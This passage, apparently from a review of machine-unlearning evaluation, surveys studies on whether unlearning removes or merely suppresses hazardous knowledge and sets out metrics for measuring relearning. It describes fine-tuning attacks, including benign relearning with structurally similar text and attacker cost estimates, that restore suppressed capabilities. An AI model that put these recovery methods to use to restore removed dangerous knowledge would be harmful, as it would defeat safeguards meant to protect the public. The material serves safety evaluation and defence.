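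Suppose we now train each model on question 1 alone. In the suppressed model, raising a is the only way to start reducing the error, so training pushes a towards 1, which also restores the other 99 answers. In the empty model, training raises k₁, and the other 99 answers stay at 0 whatever happens to a. Real networks have nothing as simple as a single switch, but fine-tuning takes small steps in whatever direction reduces the error fastest, and reconnecting intact knowledge is usually much faster than rebuilding it.

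The experiment has limits as a guide to dangerous knowledge. The models were tiny by current standards, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training data, whereas virology would be a sliver of a frontier model's. Learning a language is also different from learning a list of facts. Still, the result rules out a natural hope, that unlearning methods fail only because they imitate the never-trained model badly. Here the imitation was nearly perfect, and the capability was still easy to bring back. (It also shows that starting from random weights helps, which is the idea behind UNDO, the removal method that Lee and colleagues propose.)

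### Recovery without the forgotten data

It is hard to say exactly what a language model should have forgotten, so Siddiqui and colleagues used small image classifiers instead. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and then tried to make it forget 500 of the airplane photographs. In this setting, training the same network again without those 500 photographs is feasible and gives an exact comparison.

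For the 500 photographs, Siddiqui and colleagues picked unusual airplanes, which a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them. A network recognises a typical airplane whether or not that photograph was in its training data, so a retrained model gets nearly all typical photographs right. Relearning can't reveal anything about typical photographs, because there was nothing specific to forget. The retrained model classified slightly under half of the unusual ones correctly.

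Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on the forgotten photographs to about the same level as that of a model retrained without them, which would normally count as success. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten photographs. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at around 50% after the same fine-tuning.

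This is very clear evidence of suppression, because the relearning data contained none of the forgotten photographs and the baseline shows that training on the remaining ones doesn't enable a network to recognise them. The result also held on other datasets, with a larger network, and when the forgotten photographs came from all ten classes. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs the original model had never trained on, so reusing the original training data seems to help recovery.

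A model with good general knowledge of biology could answer many questions about dangerous biology without ever training on the dangerous papers, just as an image classifier can recognize a typical airplane in a photograph it never trained on. Every unlearning method looks the same on these questions, so safety researchers need questions that a model that never saw the papers gets wrong.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the distance between the weights before and after unlearning predicted how well a method resisted relearning. They measured this distance as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all the weights. Methods that changed the weights only a little were the easiest to reverse, while methods that changed them a lot, for instance by adding noise to every weight and then repairing the damage with the retain set, resisted much better. They also measured whether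 accuracy stays high along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This gave similar results but predicted resistance less reliably.

Distance works better as a warning than as a substitute for a baseline, even though it takes little compute and needs no second model. A small distance is a good reason to suspect suppression, but a large one doesn't establish removal, because swapping the positions of neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing anything the network computes or remembers. The methods that resisted relearning best in these experiments also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, so some of their resistance may have come from general damage to the model.

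### Slower than the baseline

An unlearned model sometimes relearns more slowly than one that never saw the material. Mandal and Gottwald (*UNO*, 2025) found this in image generators. Their unlearning method trains on the retain set while pushing the forget set's updates to be at right angles to the retain set's, so that the model can follow one set of updates without the other. They used this and several other methods to stop one small model from drawing the digit 1 and another from drawing male faces.

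They then fine-tuned each unlearned model, and a model trained only on the retain data, on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 steps. They measured how much the share of forgotten images in each model's output rose, and divided the unlearned model's rise by that of the model trained only on the retain data. A ratio of 1 means that the share changed by the same amount in both.

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 (MNIST) | Male faces (CelebA) |
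|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S, a faster variant | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| Feature unlearning | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | not reported |

In the face experiments, every method left a model that recovered more than the baseline did, so information about male faces was still in the weights. Mandal and Gottwald agree, but they take the digit results as a sign that the model had forgotten the digit 1, which is harder to accept.

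Complete removal would give a figure close to 1, because the model would behave like one that had never trained on the digit. A figure of 0.27 means that the unlearning did something else as well, or that something is wrong with the comparison. Even so, an attacker gains nothing from a model that relearns at a quarter of the normal rate, at least with this attack.

One possible explanation is damage to the model. Gradient ascent scored a perfect 0.000, but the model's score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 20.7 to 612.3. The digits were no longer recognisable, and a model that damaged can't relearn to draw a 1. Damage on this scale doesn't explain the other figures, since UNO's image quality score was 21.8, almost the same as the original model's.

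Another possibility is that the knowledge is still in the weights, but they respond badly to the first 50 steps of this particular fine-tuning. A different learning rate, or 500 steps, might bring everything back at once. Some unlearning methods are designed to obstruct fine-tuning in this way. Siddiqui and colleagues tested one, and it added no resistance in their setting.

The baseline may also be unreliable. The four methods that left the digit model's images intact all scored between 0.26 and 0.29, although they work differently. Each score was calculated by dividing by the same number, which came from one run of one retrained model. If that run learned the digit unusually fast, every score in the column would be too low. Each measurement also used only 128 generated images, so the difference between UNO and UNO-S amounts to at most three images.

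A developer could separate these explanations with extra tests. Repeating the baseline with new random weights would show how much of the result is luck. Trying several learning rates, as Lee and colleagues did, and longer runs would reveal an obstacle that only slows the start. The developer could also teach both models something unrelated that neither has trained on, such as a letter of the alphabet. If the unlearned model is slow at that too, it has become a worse learner in general. If it is slow only at the digit 1, the developer should suspect a specific obstacle and look for its cause. Until then, relearning below the baseline shouldn't count for more in a safety case than relearning at the baseline.

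The same methods and the same attack gave opposite results on images of digits and images of faces, so a developer who has shown that knowledge of one subject was removed can't assume the same for another.

### When retraining is too expensive

Mandal and Gottwald also unlearned a dog breed from a larger image generator, with 675 million parameters, but reported no relearning comparison because training a baseline would have cost too much. Tiwary and colleagues used retrained models to judge eleven unlearning methods on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, but call retrained models impractical outside evaluation. A frontier developer would need a second full training run for every claim, and several to measure how much the result depends on chance.

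A developer could use one extra training run to test several claims by filtering out virology, chemical weapons and malware together and using the resulting model as the baseline for each. This model might learn virology a little more slowly than one trained with the chemistry left in, which would make the unlearned model look worse than it is, but that is safer than making it look better. The baseline still requires a full training run, though, and most developers will want a substitute.

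A developer can train two small models, one on everything and one without the dangerous documents, then make the first unlearn the subject and compare how fast each then learns it. Lee and colleagues ran essentially this experiment. The developer must assume that the result carries over to a model perhaps a thousand times larger, which there is some reason to doubt. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that unlearning changes each weight less in very large models, and in their experiments relearning reversed small changes most easily. A developer should at least train pairs of several sizes and check whether the gap between unlearned and never-trained models widens with model size.

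Dine and Furon similarly use a pair of simple models, one of all the data and one of the retained data, and estimate the effect of deletion from the difference between them. Both models may be inaccurate, but the errors cancel if they are wrong in the same way. Their algorithm checks part of this condition first and leaves the classifier unchanged if the check fails, because in their tests the errors don't always cancel, especially when the simple models are poor. By the same logic, a pair of small models should be as alike as possible in everything except the dangerous documents. But Dine and Furon's theorem is about outputs, and nobody has proved anything similar about how much training relearning takes.

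The comparison model can be an earlier checkpoint, a copy the developer saved during training before the dangerous documents appeared. Training usually mixes subjects throughout, so the only clean copy may come from near the start, when the model still learns too poorly for a fair comparison. A developer who plans ahead can hold the dangerous documents back until the last tenth of training, save a copy just before, and train that copy on a second version of the last tenth without them. This takes about 10% of the compute of a full run. It assumes that knowledge learned late is as hard to remove as knowledge learned throughout, but late knowledge may well be easier to remove.

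Some developers train related models on filtered data for other reasons, as Anthropic did when it tested GRAM, and such a model can serve as the baseline. This assumes that the filter missed very little. If dangerous material got through, the baseline could relearn faster, and an unlearned model that only suppresses the knowledge could look like one that had lost it. The filtered model should also match the unlearned model in size and general ability, but a developer who had an equally capable model without the dangerous knowledge could release that one instead. In practice the filtered model will usually be smaller or older, so the developer has to adjust for the difference.

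Before training begins, the developer writes 200 facts about a virus that doesn't exist, picks 100 at random, and scatters them through the training data. After unlearning, testers teach the model some facts from each group and compare how fast it learns them. The 100 facts left out replace the never-trained model as the comparison, so the developer doesn't need a second model. Because the developer picks the facts at random, the only differences between the two groups are the training and chance. Sarmasarkar and colleagues rely on the same principle when they choose at random which images the model trains on and then unlearns.

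This test assumes that invented facts are as hard to erase as real ones. They are probably easier to erase, because real virology appears in thousands of documents and connects to the rest of biology, while an invented virus appears only where the developer put it. A model could therefore pass the test and still retain real knowledge. Repeating some of the invented facts hundreds of times, and linking them to real biology, would make the test harder. The developer should also leave some of them out of the forget set, to check that the unlearning removes those too.

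Invented facts and a smaller pair of models make the best combination because they depend on different assumptions. The first method tests the actual model using made-up knowledge, while the second uses the real knowledge but tests it in substitute models. If both find that relearning is no faster than learning from scratch, one mistaken assumption is not enough to explain the result. If they disagree, the developer should believe the worse result until someone finds out why. The invented facts have to be added before training starts, so a developer who first considers removal after the model is finished can use only the smaller pair.

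## Measuring relearning speed and sample efficiency

A developer who has a comparison model can fine-tune it and the unlearned model on the same documents and record how quickly each one learns. Testers pause the training at intervals, give the model the quiz, and plot its score against what the attacker has spent so far. The plot is a relearning curve. Let s(c) be the score after spending c, and let the subscripts U and N stand for the unlearned and the never-trained model. A pair of curves then yields these quantities:

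| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cost to reach a threshold L | cost(L) = the smallest c for which s(c) ≥ L |
| Score at a fixed budget B | s(B) |
| Area between the curves | ∫₀ᴮ [s_U(c) − s_N(c)] dc |
| Relearning ratio | R(L) = cost_U(L) / cost_N(L) |

The score at a fixed budget is the most direct test of a claim about what an attacker can do with that budget, but it doesn't show whether the model would have crossed the threshold one step later. Measuring how much training the model needs to reach the threshold shows how close it was. Testers rarely evaluate a model exactly when it crosses, so they estimate the crossing point. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a search for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, tested each model every 100 steps and drew a straight line between the two nearest points. If a model scores 48% after 18 million tokens and 52% after 22 million, the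 estimate for 50% is 20 million.

The area between the curves uses every evaluation, so one unlucky result affects it less. However, a large early gap that closes can produce the same area as a small gap that lasts, and an attacker would care about the difference.

The relearning ratio has roots in the 1880s, when the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his memory for nonsense syllables by measuring how much less time he needed to learn a list again. He called this reduction savings. Researchers who studied unlearning in image classifiers measured relearn time, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines as the number of passes through the forget set that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on that set. A refinement called the Anamnesis Index accepts any accuracy within α% of the original and divides the unlearned model's relearn time by a retrained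 model's.

A ratio near 1 is what removal predicts, and a ratio far below 1 is strong evidence of suppression. A ratio above 1 may reflect damage, an obstacle to fine-tuning or a faulty baseline, as with the slow relearning of the digit 1. (The figures that Mandal and Gottwald reported for image generators divide gains in score, not costs, so there a value below 1 means slow relearning.)

### What to count

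The number of steps a model needs to relearn something depends on batch size, because a step is one update of the weights and can use 16 passages of text or 256. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for single skills, such as getting out of check in chess, and later restored it to see how much training each model needed to learn the skill. With batches a quarter of the size, their chess models needed 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens but 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps. A developer who counted steps could therefore make a model look several times more resistant to relearning by using smaller batches.

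Step counts are also too coarse when relearning is fast. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a model of about 810,000 parameters to recite a secret, edited different parts of the model to suppress the secret, then retrained it on the secret. They counted the steps until the model gave the secret a probability above 0.90.

| Part of the model edited | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
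| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

The model that had lost the secret relearned it in one step, while the unedited model took two. The unedited model could already recite the secret, so its two steps don't measure relearning, and a difference of one step in a single run means very little. Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. That may be true here, but the step count can't establish it without a comparison to a model never trained on the secret, which might also learn one short string in a step or two. Testers who see counts this low should use smaller steps and evaluate after each one.

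Tokens are a better unit for measuring relearning when an attacker has little data, and floating-point operations (FLOP, meaning additions and multiplications) are better when the attacker has little computing power. Some older studies measured relearning time in seconds, but that time depends on the hardware.

Testers also have to decide when to start counting tokens. Marosi and Antal ran 50 preparatory steps, without any of the withheld chess moves, to restore the settings of the training software. Their most advanced chess models acquired the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a model with random weights needs if those steps are excluded, and 3.1% to 7.5% if they are included. An attacker has to run the preparation too, so it belongs in the absolute token count. It should stay out of the ratio, because adding the same amount to both counts pulls the ratio towards 1. For example,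 if two models need 1 million and 10 million tokens, the ratio is 0.1. Adding 6 million tokens of preparation to each raises it to 0.44, which makes the unlearning look much better than it was.

### Why a safety case needs the ratio and the cost

In an invented example, a model with 7 billion parameters counts as dangerous if it scores 50% on a test of hazardous knowledge. The unlearned model reaches 50% after 20 million tokens of relearning, and the never-trained model after 200 million, so the ratio is 0.1.

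Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about 2 to run the token through the model and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. The two attacks therefore cost

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) = 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

On one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, relearning takes about 35 minutes in the unlearned model and 5.8 hours in the never-trained one.

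Suppose the developer finds a better unlearning method, and the unlearned model also needs 200 million tokens. The ratio is then 1, but anyone with the documents can still train the knowledge into the model in an afternoon on one chip. A safety case therefore needs both the ratio and the absolute amount of training required.

Marosi and Antal's chess experiments came close to this situation. They skipped the training signal for every move played in check, about 7% of positions, but left the moves in the games the model read. They compared these never-supervised models with others that had learned to escape check and then lost the skill, either because the training signal stopped or through unlearning by gradient ascent or a method like RMU. The never-supervised models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as the others needed to relearn it. This is a relearning ratio of 0.05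 to 0.2 and clear evidence that the skill had been suppressed in the others. But the never-supervised models still needed less than 1% of the training required to learn the skill from random weights, not counting the preparation, so an attacker would have needed very little training even if removal had been perfect.

The never-supervised models needed few tokens to learn the rule because the rest of the chess games had taught them most of what they needed. Marosi and Antal checked this with a scrambled rule, in which a fixed shuffle replaced each correct reply with a different move. Models with random weights needed nearly the same number of tokens to learn the real and scrambled rules. The never-supervised models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule, so their head start was specific to real chess. Similarly, a model that knows ordinary biology well would probably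 need few tokens to learn dangerous virology, even if it had never been trained on it.

A model also needs fewer tokens to acquire missing knowledge as its general ability improves. Marosi and Antal withheld the names of capital cities from two 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text, then restored them at different points in training. Midway, the models needed 15% and 22% of the tokens that learning from random weights would take. By the end, they needed 1.8% and 1.1%. A developer therefore can't use a measurement from one model to support a safety case for its more capable successor, even if the ratio stays at 1. Tests on small stand-in models are also likely to overstate how many tokens the full model would need.

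A ratio can also mislead if the two models start from different scores, since a model that starts at 40% has less to regain than one that starts at 25%. Marosi and Antal dealt with this by counting the never-supervised model's tokens from the point where its score matched the other model's starting score. On a grammar skill in web text, where the removal methods had only partly lowered the score, the never-supervised models then needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens as the others, a much smaller gap than in chess.

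### The tamper resistance integral

Many evaluations test a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is much harder to break than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They propose a score that covers the whole attack, from step 0 to step T:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

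TRS is the tamper resistance score at step t, and TRI is the tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked eleven models for 500 steps each and tested them every 100 steps. Their published TRI scores run from 0.145 to 0.358, which implies that they scaled the length of the attack to 1, making the TRI an average over the attack.

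The TRI multiplies safety by capability at each point in the attack before averaging, so that a model gets credit only when it is safe and useful at the same time. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, and perfectly capable but unsafe for the second half. Safety and capability both average 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25. The TRI is 0 because either safety or capability is 0 at every point.

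The product of safety and capability is also low for models that resist tampering only because they no longer work well. A Llama model trained with TAR, a defence that simulates attacks during training, came last, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144. That safety score means it answered about 8% of questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer.

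The TRI is weak evidence of removal, though, because models that differ widely in what they know can get the same score. A model that guesses on every WMDP question throughout the attack and has a capability of 0.4 scores 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a capability of 0.75 also scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Phi-3-Mini, an ordinary small model with no tampering defence, scored highest in the comparison. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316, a smaller difference than the 0.022 change in the undefended model's score when the batch size was halved. Dahlgren and Muhamed did not include a baseline model that had never been trained on the dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants to use the TRI in a removal claim would have to calculate it for both their own model and such a baseline, then compare the two.

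### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the area under the error curve. Let E(t) be the model's error on the forget set after t steps of training on it, and E* the lowest error that this training can reach. Then

RCD = ∫₀^∞ [E(t) − E*] dt

In practice, the relearning convergence delay is the sum of the gap E(t) − E* over a finite number of steps. A model that relearns slowly keeps a large gap for longer, so its delay is higher.

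Tran and Woo also prove limits on the delay when the attacker uses gradient descent, the simplest training rule:

0 ≤ RCD ≤ κ · [E(0) − E*]

The proof treats the loss as a convex bowl. The condition number κ is the bowl's steepest curvature divided by its shallowest. In a round bowl, κ is 1 and training moves straight to the bottom. In a long, narrow bowl, κ is large and training is slow, because steps small enough for the steep sides make little progress along the floor. The more general version of the bound assumes that the curvature stays between a positive number μ (strong convexity) and a larger number β (smoothness), and it replaces κ with β/μ. Each step then removes at least a fraction μ/β of the remaining gap, so at most (1 − μ/β)ᵗ of the starting gap is left after t steps. Adding this up over all steps bounds the delay at β/μ times the starting gap. With β/μ = 100 and a starting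 gap of 2, the delay is at most 200.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others, so the shallowest curvature can be zero or negative, and κ is then no longer meaningful. Tran and Woo also assume that training on the forget set always ends at the same weights, wherever it starts. Even if all these assumptions held, the result would give only an upper bound on relearning time. A developer making a safety case needs to know that relearning takes at least some amount of time, and the lower bound here is zero.

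The delay also depends on both how badly a model starts and how slowly it recovers. A model whose gap starts at 10 and halves at every step has a delay of 20, and so does a model whose gap starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per step. The first model's gap falls to 0.1 in 7 steps, while the second model's takes 45. An unlearning method can therefore raise its score by making the model's initial answers very bad, without making the knowledge harder to restore.

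In image classifiers, Tran and Woo found that the ranking of unlearning methods mostly held when they changed the size of the training steps. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion with Adam, a training rule that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In that model, their own two components for slowing relearning, gradient ascent and noise, slightly sped it up. Adding them lowered the delay from 538.0 to 517.2 with one existing unlearning method and from 530.4 to 506.5 with another. Tran and Woo attributed this to Adam. An attacker can use any training rule, so a delay measured with gradient descent alone is poor evidence of the delay an attacker would face.

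### Rankings that depend on the threshold

The invented example used a threshold of 50%. Suppose the developer has two unlearned versions of that model, X and Y, and records the millions of tokens that each needs to reach three different scores:

| Threshold | X | Y | Never-trained | Ratio for X | Ratio for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
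| 60% | 100 | 30 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

Y looks ten times as resistant as X at the 35% threshold, but X looks more than three times as resistant as Y at 60%. This could happen if X had kept a few facts that were very easy to recover and lost the rest, while Y had kept nearly everything but needed 10 million tokens of training to recover it. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can choose which of the two looks more resistant.

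Real curves cross too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with three ways of filtering medical text out of the training data. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on everything. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model started out much worse at this than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost at once. It reached the target with 1.5 times fewer tokens than the model with whole documents filtered out, and 13 times fewer than the model with individual medical tokens removed. With a very lenient target, the filtered models would have passed before any fine-tuning and RMU would have looked like the strongest safeguard. (Using those two filtered models as baselines gives ratios of 0.67 and 0.08 for the same RMU model, so the choice of baseline matters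 at least as much.)

Before the tests begin, the developer should set the threshold at the lowest score considered dangerous in the safety case. The developer should also publish the whole curve so that reviewers can try other thresholds. The number of training tokens needed can rise steeply as the model approaches full recovery. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model with most documents about the programming language Rust filtered out. Closing half of its gap to an unfiltered model took 2.1% of the tokens needed when training from random weights, and closing nine tenths took 13%.

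### Chance, unfinished runs and the best attack

Chance affects how fast a model learns, so one relearning run per model is not enough. Marosi and Antal treat a training run from one set of starting weights as the unit of evidence, and count several relearning runs from the same model as repeated measurements of that model. A reviewer needs repeated measurements of the unlearned model because the safety case concerns that particular model. The model never trained on the dangerous material represents every model the developer might have trained without it, so the developer should ideally train several.

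Suppose three never-trained models need 150, 200 and 270 million tokens, and attacks on the unlearned model take between 18 and 23 million. The ratio could then be from 0.07 to 0.15, and the developer should report that range. *Lost but not erased* used bootstrapping over model seeds, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the set of trained models and recalculating the result for each sample. With only three models, the range this produces is usually too narrow.

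Some runs never reach the threshold, so the testers know only that reaching it takes more training than they ran. Statisticians call such a result censored. If the unlearned model needs 20 million tokens and the never-trained one is still below the threshold after 400 million, the ratio is below 0.05. If neither model reaches the threshold, the ratio is unknown. This happened when Rupa and Andy fine-tuned their edited model and a randomly initialised one on background text that never contained the secret, and neither came close to recovering it.

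Leaving out runs that did not reach the threshold would bias the comparison. When Marosi and Antal restored only 10% of the withheld chess moves, the never-supervised models reached the threshold in 5 of 13 runs, and the models that had once had the skill reached it in 51 of 52. Averaging only the successful runs would ignore the eight slowest never-supervised runs and push the ratio between the two groups towards 1. Of the 51 successful runs, 26 were already at the threshold when the moves were restored, after a warm-up that included none of the withheld moves, so they needed less training than the test could measure. Reporting the median avoids both problems as long as it falls among the runs for which the amount of training needed is known.

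Results should not be averaged over attacks as they are over random seeds, because an attacker chooses the attack. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* fine-tuned an unlearned model on two sets of harmless sentences. Sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones restored almost everything after about 24 steps, while sentences that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect. If four attacks need 20, 300, 400 and 500 million tokens, the average is 305 million, but the attacker needs only 20 million. Dahlgren and Muhamed average the TRI over four attacks, which can hide such a weakness. A safety case should report the attack that needs the least training and list the others.

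For the ratio, testers should search equally hard on each model for the attack that needs the least training. Rathi and Radford did this for one setting, choosing for each model the learning rate that reached the target in the fewest steps. If testers try fifty attacks on the never-trained model and three on the unlearned one, they will probably miss the best attack on the unlearned model, and the ratio will be too high. The fastest of fifty runs may also be fast by chance, which testers can check by repeating it with new seeds. If an attack takes 2 million tokens but works only one time in ten, an attacker should expect to use about 20 million.

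## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

If the relearning data contain the answers to the quiz, a rising score may show only that the tester has taught the model those answers. Comparing the model with one that was never trained on the dangerous knowledge would help, but most developers don't have such a model. Testers can also choose relearning data that leave the answers out, as in the invented island example.

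### Testing on facts the attacker doesn't have

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a general test. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) If a model has really lost this fact, its weights should look the same, apart from the usual randomness of training, as they would have if the right answer had been 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

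I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly calculate how much information a large language model's weights hold about the answers, but an attacker's accuracy sets a minimum. On questions with two equally likely answers, guessing gets 50% right. If an attacker gets 90% right, Fano's inequality, a standard result, implies that the attacker has at least 0.53 bits of information about the average answer, out of a possible 1. If the attacker has no other source of information about the answers, it must come from the weights. Low accuracy proves much less, because the attacker may have used a poor method.

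The test has five steps:

1. The developer collects facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another or from general knowledge.
2. The developer unlearns all of them.
3. The tester randomly splits them into a training set T and a held-out set V.
4. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
5. The tester measures the model's accuracy on V.

If unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, training the model to state the facts in T should also uncover those in V. Because T contains no information about the facts in V, the tester can train the model for much longer than in an ordinary relearning test without teaching it those facts.

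Deeb and Roger built four datasets for this:

| Dataset | Contents | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training |
| MMLU | Academic questions, grouped into categories with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning |

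To make the WMDP questions independent, Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code does, which left only 785 of 3,260 questions. The test therefore provides little evidence about skills. This is a serious gap for a safety case about cyberattacks because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a capability like programming doesn't divide into independent facts.

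### How much came back

Deeb and Roger unlearned each dataset from Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in three ways: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on random wrong answers. They used plain sentences to unlearn and multiple-choice questions to relearn and test, so a method couldn't succeed by suppressing one format. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

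The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. It was at least 88% for all three methods on facts from the original training, so most of what the methods had appeared to remove was still in the weights.

This rate makes no allowance for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, but a model that guessed every answer would have a rate of 36%. A developer can correct for this by subtracting the never-trained model's score:

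held-out recovery = (s_U − s_N) / (s_O − s_N)

Here s_U, s_N and s_O are the scores of the unlearned, never-trained and original models on V, all after the same training on T. If the never-trained model scores 25%, the example gives (62 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 82%. The correction matters more when recovery is low.

Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. RepNoise, a defence meant to obstruct fine-tuning, failed too, although defeating it took a wider search over learning rates and training lengths.

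Deeb and Roger checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge by building a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays while changing only the second half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so unlearning had to suppress the birthdays person by person. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Deeb and Roger caution that the test might still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

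### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results were different for Random Birthdays, a set of invented facts that the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. RMU still only hid the facts, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers. That may amount to no recovery. If the original model scored 90%, a 35% recovery rate would mean a score of 31.5%, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same retraining.

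So two methods that failed on knowledge from the original training seemed to work on knowledge added later. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, researchers who teach a finished model some invented facts and then unlearn them will overestimate how well their method works on real dangerous knowledge. The evidence comes from one dataset, though, and the random birthdays in it had no connection to anything else the model had learned, which could also have made them easier to remove.

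An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for these birthdays. In that version, a few names appeared twice with different dates, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. A small flaw in the facts can evidently reverse the conclusion, so a safety case should let reviewers inspect the facts.

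### Relearning text without the answers

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied benign relearning, in which the fine-tuning text is harmless and doesn't contain the answers. In one experiment, they made a small model unlearn ten of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked it to name the authors' other books.

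The unlearned model named a missing book in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on how long it was fine-tuned. A model that had never learned about the authors scored 0% after training on the same text, so the text can't have taught the titles. Longer training made recovery worse. In one case, the model gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", after 30 steps. After 48 steps, it invented a title resembling the one in the relearning text, so a tester who checked only at the end would have missed the recovery.

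Hu and colleagues also tested dangerous knowledge from the original training. They used GPT-4 to write general background text related to 15 WMDP questions and to filter out anything that answered them. They asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model graded its answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent. After relearning on the background text, it averaged 6.2, about the same as before unlearning.

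This is weaker evidence than the result on invented authors, because there was no comparison model that had never been trained on the material. The unlearned model often produced strings of repeated fragments, so part of the improvement may just be that relearning restored its fluent English. The grading was also generous. One relearned model received a 6 for answering a question about attacking smart homes with a general essay on smart-home security.

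Hu and colleagues set out to explain why related text helps. They trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, but in none when it had appeared only once. Relearning one half of a strong association can apparently restore the other half.

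### Topic or sentence structure

These results suggest that relearning text works best when it shares a topic with the forgotten material. A later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm this, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found a flaw in the comparison. Each model trained for one pass through its relearning set, so models with larger sets received more updates. When the researchers trained every model for the same number of steps and took its best score along the way, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For knowledge about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

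The researchers argue that similar sentence structure matters more than shared subject matter in restoring forgotten knowledge. They made a model forget the full names of invented authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors and was worded much like the forgotten questions. The similarly worded questions restored 80% of the forgotten names after 23 steps, while the questions about the same authors had restored none after 47. A model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0% after fine-tuning on either set.

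In a test with Harry Potter questions, the on-topic text had little effect, even though it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions. Questions with the same structure about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", did bring the knowledge back.

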